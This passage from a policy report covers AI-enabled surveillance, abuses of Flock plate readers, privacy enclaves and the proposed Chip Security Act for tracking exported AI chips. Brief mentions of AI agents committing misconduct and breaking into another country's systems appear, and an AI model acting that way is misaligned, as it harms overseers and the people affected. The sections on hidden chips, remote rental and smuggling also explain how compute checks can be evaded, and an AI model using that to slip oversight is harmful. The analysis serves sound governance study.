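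Comparing places that had the technology with places that didn't wouldn't show whether it worked, because the places with the most unrest bought the most. The study instead used weather, which the police can't control. Some weather makes protests more likely, particularly when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase in unrest from such weather was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras without facial recognition didn't have this effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools.

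Unlike the weather, police purchases of facial recognition weren't random, so a force that bought it may have become more repressive in other ways at the same time. The researchers could test only some of these alternative explanations. The basic estimate of a one-quarter reduction is also statistically weak, although it gets stronger with some added controls. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

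If the finding is right, surveillance may deter protesters more effectively than the attackers it is supposed to stop. Unlike someone willing to die in an attack, most protesters expect to go on living and working in the same city. One person's presence in a crowd also changes little, so even a modest chance of punishment can keep a protester at home. A surveillance system with a poor record against terrorism could therefore still be very useful to an autocrat.

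### When watching no longer takes many people

Mass surveillance used to require many people. The Stasi's informers made up 1% of East Germany's 16 million people, or 160,000. At the cost per conversation of Anthropic's Clio, summarising ten machine-readable conversations a day for each of 16 million people would cost about $29 million a year, or less than $2 a person. This excludes the cost of collecting the conversations, but people now type many of them into devices that already store them.

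Flock's cameras record 20 billion number plates a month. Writing them down by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 170,000 full-time workers.

Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the public has been relying on the watchers' inability to analyse everything they collect. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the Guardian, recalls that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse. When Congress asked for results, the agency could show little more than a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. AI could now connect people's anonymous accounts, purchases and movements as they happen. After talking to police, former spies and people in AI companies, Ball concludes that only policy and budgets prevent pervasive surveillance. Ball's most frightening example, in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI personas to infiltrate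 protest groups, is hypothetical.

Evidence about how intelligence agencies already use AI is mostly indirect. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* infers from leaked documents, procurement notices and the agencies' own statements that they use it to map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. This seems plausible, but outsiders can't tell how well the tools work or how often the agencies use them. The report also finds that British law exempts British intelligence agencies from many rules that apply to other public bodies.

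The Chinese study has firmer evidence that AI replaces people who do surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Hiring fewer officers saves money, but it also removes people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist. Snowden was one of thousands with access to the NSA's secrets. A programme that needed only a dozen people would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

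### Whether watching the watchers has restrained them

Brin's remedy of letting the public watch the watchers has been tested in practice with Flock. Some police forces have had to release their search logs under public records laws, and a website called Have I Been Flocked lets people look up a number plate in them. In Milwaukee, people who did so discovered that an officer had searched for their cars nearly 180 times in two months. The officer resigned, and the department took away most officers' access to Flock. Reporters who noticed odd patterns in public logs exposed other officers in Florida and Indiana.

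Supervisors did worse, although they had the records all along. Internal investigations were the first to uncover only a few of the dozens of cases that the Institute for Justice examined. Most came to light because a victim complained, usually about stalking more generally. This supports Brin's belief that outsiders will find abuses that insiders miss, at least when the outsiders have a personal reason to look.

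But discovering abuse doesn't necessarily restrain it. These officers made hundreds or thousands of searches even though the system logged them, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to check. In April 2026 Flock introduced a tool that automatically looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car, but each police force can choose whether to turn it on. Penalties are uncertain too. Idaho's attorney general said his office couldn't prosecute a former sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, because misusing a plate reader isn't itself a crime in the state.

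Publicity has restrained institutions more clearly than individuals. The police in Lufkin, Texas, disabled all their Flock cameras after prosecutors accused an officer of making more than 10,000 improper searches. TechSpot cites a report that 53 municipalities in 20 states have rejected or deactivated the cameras. Nobody has yet measured whether officers misuse the system less where the logs are public.

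The end of COINTELPRO also fits this pattern. In March 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they found to newspapers. The FBI closed the programme the next month. Congress later created permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies and a special court to approve national security wiretaps, but that court went on to approve the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Exposure did restrain a powerful agency, but only 15 years after the programme began and because of a burglary.

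The case of the woman in Georgia also illustrates Schneier's point that information is worth more to the powerful. She knew that the police chief was tracking her and had his text messages admitting it, but, as she asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" A judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove that the abuse was continuing.

### Changing the rules inside an enclave

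The privacy strategy would try to make such searches impossible. Suppose Flock's cameras sent every number plate, encrypted, to a secure enclave that held a list of plates a judge had approved for searching. The enclave would report any match to the police and delete everything else. An officer couldn't look up an ex-girlfriend without first deceiving a judge, and a thief who broke in would find very little. But the police also couldn't trace the past movements of a car they began to suspect only today.

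This would protect well against private misuse and theft but poorly against political use. If the FBI's leaders had controlled the list in the 1960s, they could have added King's car, and the enclave would have reported it as reliably as a stolen one. So someone outside the agency has to decide what counts as a match.

A broader objection to private monitoring is that it is only a short step from open surveillance. Critics argue that once every camera or AI service has a filter that reads everything, a government can look for protesters as well as murderers just by changing the filter's rule. They add that agencies that want to see everything will welcome a privacy-preserving system as a way to get the equipment installed.

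Singapore's Covid contact-tracing system gives some support to this fear. The app stored encrypted records of which phones had been close to each other, and the government said it would use them only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the records for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law that still allowed this, but only for serious crimes.

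Supporters can reply that public logs would expose any such change, since new software would alter the enclave's attestation and a phone can be set to send data only to versions on a public list. A government then couldn't secretly widen the system by changing the software. That is an improvement on Flock, where an improper search looks much like a proper one.

The reply is weaker if the rule is in a list or a trained model rather than in readable code. The police can't publish a list of suspects' number plates, and even a list that is used honestly changes every day. A hash would show that the list had changed, but not that the new entries were journalists. Outsiders would have to rely on an inspector who could see the list, or test each new version of the model.

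Public notice also helps only if people can stop the change. Singapore's minister spoke openly in parliament. Frightened voters may also welcome a change, as in Brin's ratchet effect.

The designers could make the rules harder to change by requiring several organisations to approve each change. Suppose a new rule needs signatures from five of seven independent bodies, and each has a 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five give in is about 0.5%, compared with 20% for a single body. But one government could threaten all seven, so some of them should be where it can't threaten them. Few governments would accept that arrangement for their own police.

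Deletion protects people better than any promise about future rules. If the enclave has deleted last year's records, a new government can start watching its opponents today but can't look up whom they met last year. An ordinary archive would let it search the past as well. The step to open surveillance is short in either case, but it is shorter if the system keeps its data, even in encrypted form.

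### Privacy as cover for wrongdoing

Companies and governments also use privacy to avoid scrutiny. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site with data from volunteers who had installed their software. Facebook said that its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had required it to act. It may also have had genuine worries about other users' data, but an official at the commission, which was responsible for protecting those users, replied that Facebook's claim was inaccurate and that the agreement allowed exceptions for research in the public interest.

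From 1976 to 2020, New York State treated police officers' disciplinary records as confidential personnel files, so people who complained about an officer often couldn't find out whether others had made the same complaint. TechSpot reports that critics have accused Flock of trying to limit public access to information about police searches. Those searches exposed drivers' movements, but hiding information about them would mainly have protected the officers and the company.

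Stronger privacy technology could make this abuse easier, because deleting records to protect users from a future government could also keep evidence of wrongdoing from investigators. A company that had been slow to disclose its agents' misconduct, as OpenAI was, could run them in enclaves that deleted the records, and then truthfully say that it had nothing to disclose. A government could do the same with a programme to watch its opponents.

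One way out is to protect the privacy of the people being monitored while publishing what the people monitoring them do. A Flock search log contains a driver's number plate, which deserves protection, and an officer's name and reason for searching, which are part of a public job. If anyone can look up any plate in the log, a stalker can learn whether the police are interested in his victim's car, and a suspect can check whether they are looking for his. The police could publish each officer's searches without the plates and let drivers who prove they own a car see who has searched for it. A judge could approve a delay if an investigation needs one. Under this system, the woman in Georgia could have checked her own record without asking the police chief.

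The same separation would work for AI agents. Their owners' messages could stay sealed while the company kept a record of which systems the agents had entered and who had approved the access. A company that refused to show an inspector even this record would be protecting itself rather than its users.

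## Coverage of the whole world

Rules about who may see camera footage or an agent's log matter only where those records exist. Much of the world's AI work takes place where no inspector, auditor or neighbour can see it. To judge a strategy's coverage, we need to know what share of dangerous activity it could reach, what it would cost, how soon it could start and who would have to agree.

### How many chips there are

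Chips are easier to count than agents or people. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip may count as several. Together the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher figure of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from about 2.5 million in early 2024.

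Relatively few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the largest American cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese customers, and Epoch has traced about 78% of frontier chips to an owner. Even fewer companies design the chips. The January count covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, all American except Huawei. American law can therefore reach most of the supply, but it can't reach Huawei, which supplies China.

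Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish who uses it, because most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The top labs also don't use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Inspectors who visited only those labs would miss most of it, although OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025.

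The number of chips inspectors could miss and still prevent a training run depends on the size of the run. The table assumes that each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in Gloria Z's example of a data centre, and that a project runs its hidden chips at full speed for a year.

| Size of the run, in operations | Hidden chips needed | Share of 21.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the proposed treaty's strict limit) | About 32 | 0.00015% |
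| 10²⁶ | About 3,200 | 0.015% |
| 10²⁸ | About 320,000 | 1.5% |

A real project would need more chips than the table shows, because training rarely uses a chip's full speed. But the two estimates of the world's stock differ by about 6 million chips, nearly 20 times the largest number of hidden chips in the table. The estimates may not cover exactly the same chips or dates. Even so, inspectors couldn't find a hidden project by subtracting the declared chips from an outside estimate of the total. They would need sales records from the designers and factories, and some way to follow each chip afterwards.

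### Chips that go missing

Some chips have already reached places where American law forbids sending them. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had made a similar admission to House investigators that week, but he says Nvidia didn't know about the smuggling (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

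Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts at $13.3 billion. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to show Nvidia some of the boxes there. He still believes Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about diversion. The case shows that an inspection can be useful even when it finds nothing, because a buyer's reluctance is a warning, although that warning can come late.

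American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In March 2026 they indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* reports that the defendants in one case allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse. It also describes an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 a chip, closer to the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 may be servers.

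A consignment of 600 chips is tiny compared with a stock of 21 million, but at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips could reach the treaty's strict limit in 19 days. The consignment would matter much less under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which the same chips would take more than five years to reach.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would require exporters to keep track of AI chips after selling them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval in March. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It gives the Commerce Department four ways to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip:

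- Somebody periodically visits the buyer's data centre and checks that the chips are there.
- A company periodically confirms that it can account for every chip. It must be American, or one that the department considers reliable. The bill calls this an attestation, though it comes from a company and not from a chip.
- The chip answers a message, or "ping", from a trusted server at a known place.
- The exporter uses any other method that the department thinks can give significant confidence.

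A ping can show that a chip is within a certain distance, because signals take time to travel. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can also delay it. The check also assumes that the reply came from that chip.

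This kind of check fits the privacy strategy well because it reveals a chip's rough location and nothing about what the chip is computing. But a Chinese company could therefore rent a correctly located chip in Malaysia over the internet without the check detecting it. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on such remote use, and Congress is considering a separate measure.

If the bill became law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, it would take effect roughly as follows.

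| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Report to Congress on which methods to use |
| September 2027 | Publish proposed rules |
| December 2027 | Issue final rules and require a method for exported chips |
| December 2028 | Assess possible improvements, then repeat the assessment each year for three years |
| About December 2030 | No duty, but it may require improvements from the first assessment until about this date |

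These deadlines are slow for an industry whose stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the stock tripled again in 2027, two thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of that year would be less than a year old, and any of it that was exported could have shipped without a required check. Once the rule was in force, the same growth would help, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones.

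Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the first version of the bill, from May 2025, would have required a method within 180 days. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection seems right. Inspectors under New START chose what to look at and gave little warning, and the Commerce Department could write the same practices into its rules.

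The bill has wide exemptions. It wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States or to chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres. It wouldn't authorise the department to demand a remote kill switch or a physical change to the hardware, and the department could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and foreign chips were plentiful. The department could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but wouldn't have to. Rehman would make this record compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify compliance with a later treaty.

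The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly to pay ten more officials. The estimate covers only part of the cost to business. It includes some requests for information, which would cost companies less than $214 million a year, but leaves out new conditions on export licences because a licence is not legally a mandate. With only ten more officials, the government would have to leave nearly all the checking to the companies.

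### Who objects to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) called the tracking methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association, whose members include Nvidia, also feared that costly and unproven features would reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks technically feasible, and that prototypes already ran on H100s. Trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before any law required it. The fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody could produce that proof without deploying the technology.

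An account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, casts more doubt on the objection. He said that when he discussed the details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

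Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account easier to believe. On 30 November the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it hard for the industry to claim that tracking is impossible, though it can still say that nobody has tested tracking at full scale, since those chips are probably around 1% of the world's AI compute or less.

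Nvidia has a better argument against features that go beyond tracking. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). The current bill would not require kill switches or backdoors. But Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, and in the new year he intends to propose licences for operating advanced chips. An American official who could switch off a Jakarta hospital's computers would have far more power than one who could only see which country they were in.

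Chinese officials object to both. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip it sold there had tracking or shutdown features. A year later Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Inspectable software could reassure a buyer that a location check wasn't hiding a back door, but it wouldn't satisfy Beijing, because the check is mainly meant to keep chips out of China.

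Tracking without consent could also reduce its coverage by giving Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. American officials hope that China can't make enough advanced chips for this to matter soon. The MATCH Act, one of the related bills, would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make these chips.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to add all three bills to the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The third, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a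 defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not published this year's final text, which could differ from the June version.

### What escapes a check on chips

Even perfect tracking of chips would miss models that anyone can already download. Suppose 100,000 people have copies of an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. If 99% of them delete it when a government asks, 1,000 people still have it, and any of them can make more copies.

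Checks on the leading companies therefore protect the public from a new ability only temporarily. The Singapore Consensus estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. If a company finds that its newest model can help someone make a weapon, people may be able to run a similar model unmonitored after about that long. Governments could use the time to prepare vaccines or tighten controls on laboratory supplies, but inspecting data centres could not extend it unless developers stopped publishing such models.

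Small computers are the next gap. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and many open-weight models run on a single machine. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as data-centre chips. The bill exempts these gaming chips, which is sensible because tracking them would mean monitoring millions of people who play games to find a handful who might be dangerous.

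Developers also keep reducing the computing needed to build a model of a given ability. If the amount falls by two thirds each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the number of chips needed to finish it in a year would fall from about 3,200 to 32. With today's H100s, the site's power use would fall from about 4 megawatts to about 40 kilowatts, roughly what 14 electric kettles draw. Both sites are below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection becomes reliable, but the larger one would need an industrial power supply.

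The largest training runs may keep growing even as older abilities need less computing power, so checks on chips could remain useful for the newest and most powerful models. These checks work less well against dangers that require only a fixed level of ability. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help an attacker, the number of computers that can run a model with that skill will only increase.

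### How far wider transparency would reach

More openness would close some of these gaps, but its milder forms would miss the most important ones. The cameras in Brin's second city might expose a hall of smuggled chips, but the city would still keep them out of a home where somebody runs a downloaded model.

Total research transparency could even make the problem worse, because the published algorithms would include some that reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. The AI Futures Project hopes to discourage the invention of such algorithms, but anybody outside the agreement could keep inventing them.

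More directly, a government could extend Foster's proposed licences to every powerful chip, including those in home computers, and make the owner's permission to run one depend on which models the machine held. This would cover some downloaded models, but millions of people would have to ask a government before they could use their own computers. It would also create a central switch that a thief or a new regime could take over.

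Bostrom's freedom tags would reach furthest, since they would record people at home. The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What it could reach | Main cost | How soon | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking exported chips | New data-centre chips sent abroad | Extra work for exporters and buyers | December 2027, under the June text | The US Congress, then foreign buyers |
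| Compute verification | Work in declared data centres | A goal of 1–10% of the price of the hardware | Inspectors at once; full technical checks in years | Every country taking part |
| Total research transparency | AI research at open sites | Trade secrets and much of the American lead | After a deal between the US and China | Both governments |
| Freedom tags | What people do, even at home | Over $1 trillion a year, and nearly everyone's privacy | Unknown, since no state has built them | Every state, or a power that could force them |

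At roughly $30,000 each, the world's 21.3 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $640 billion. Compute verification would cost between $6.4 billion and $64 billion if it met Cankaya's goals. A single year of freedom tags would cost at least 17 times as much, and the extra money would mainly pay for monitoring lone attackers.

Governments can guard against some lone attackers more cheaply by monitoring what they need to buy. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. This control would apply whether the customer had used a chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook. It would fail in countries that let anybody sell DNA-making machines, so it too needs wide international agreement, but far more governments might agree to control a laboratory product than to film their citizens.

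### Who would agree

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in the United States during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes laws that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading American labs. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

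An American law of this kind could cover the companies with the most advanced models without waiting for a treaty. It would not cover Chinese developers, and a rule that slowed only American companies would lose support as their rivals caught up. The Center for American Progress therefore urged the American and Chinese governments to use a meeting planned for September to start creating time for AI safety.

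Analysts disagree about what such talks should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Brookings objects that this treats a dialogue about risk as if it were an arms control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a "crisis management mechanism" instead. That would be easier to agree on, and it might help after an agent from one country broke into the other's systems, but it wouldn't give either side evidence about a secret training run.

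Beijing opposes American chip controls, but it already requires developers to register and test their AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, and thinks both countries would gain from sharing safety tests. However, Washington can learn little from a Chinese register that it can't check. The Chip Security Act is what this report calls one-way surveillance, because it would let American officials locate chips abroad while exempting those at home, and it gives Beijing no corresponding right to check anything.

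A reciprocal scheme could begin with human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside labs and data centres could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for sites that both governments know about, but starting with inspectors would require the governments to accept the most intrusive kind of check first. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that they may refuse if the inspectors would learn too much beyond what they came to check.

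In November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers set out a wider range of options in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They first turn broad aims into specific claims that somebody can check. They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which roughly correspond to inspectors and auditors, cryptographic and hardware proofs, and monitoring of chips and data centres. The three are meant to complement one another, which makes sense because they have different weaknesses. An inspector can notice an odd answer but learns secrets, a proof can protect secrets but covers only what somebody has declared, and a count of chips can reveal missing hardware but not what it was doing.

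The researchers don't speak for either government, and they say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They want the two countries to develop the tools in ways both can trust, which would mean engineers from both sides examining the same equipment. If Congress passes the defence bill as its leaders plan, the newest American chips would be off limits in China for at least 18 months, so the engineers may have to do this work outside China or on older chips.
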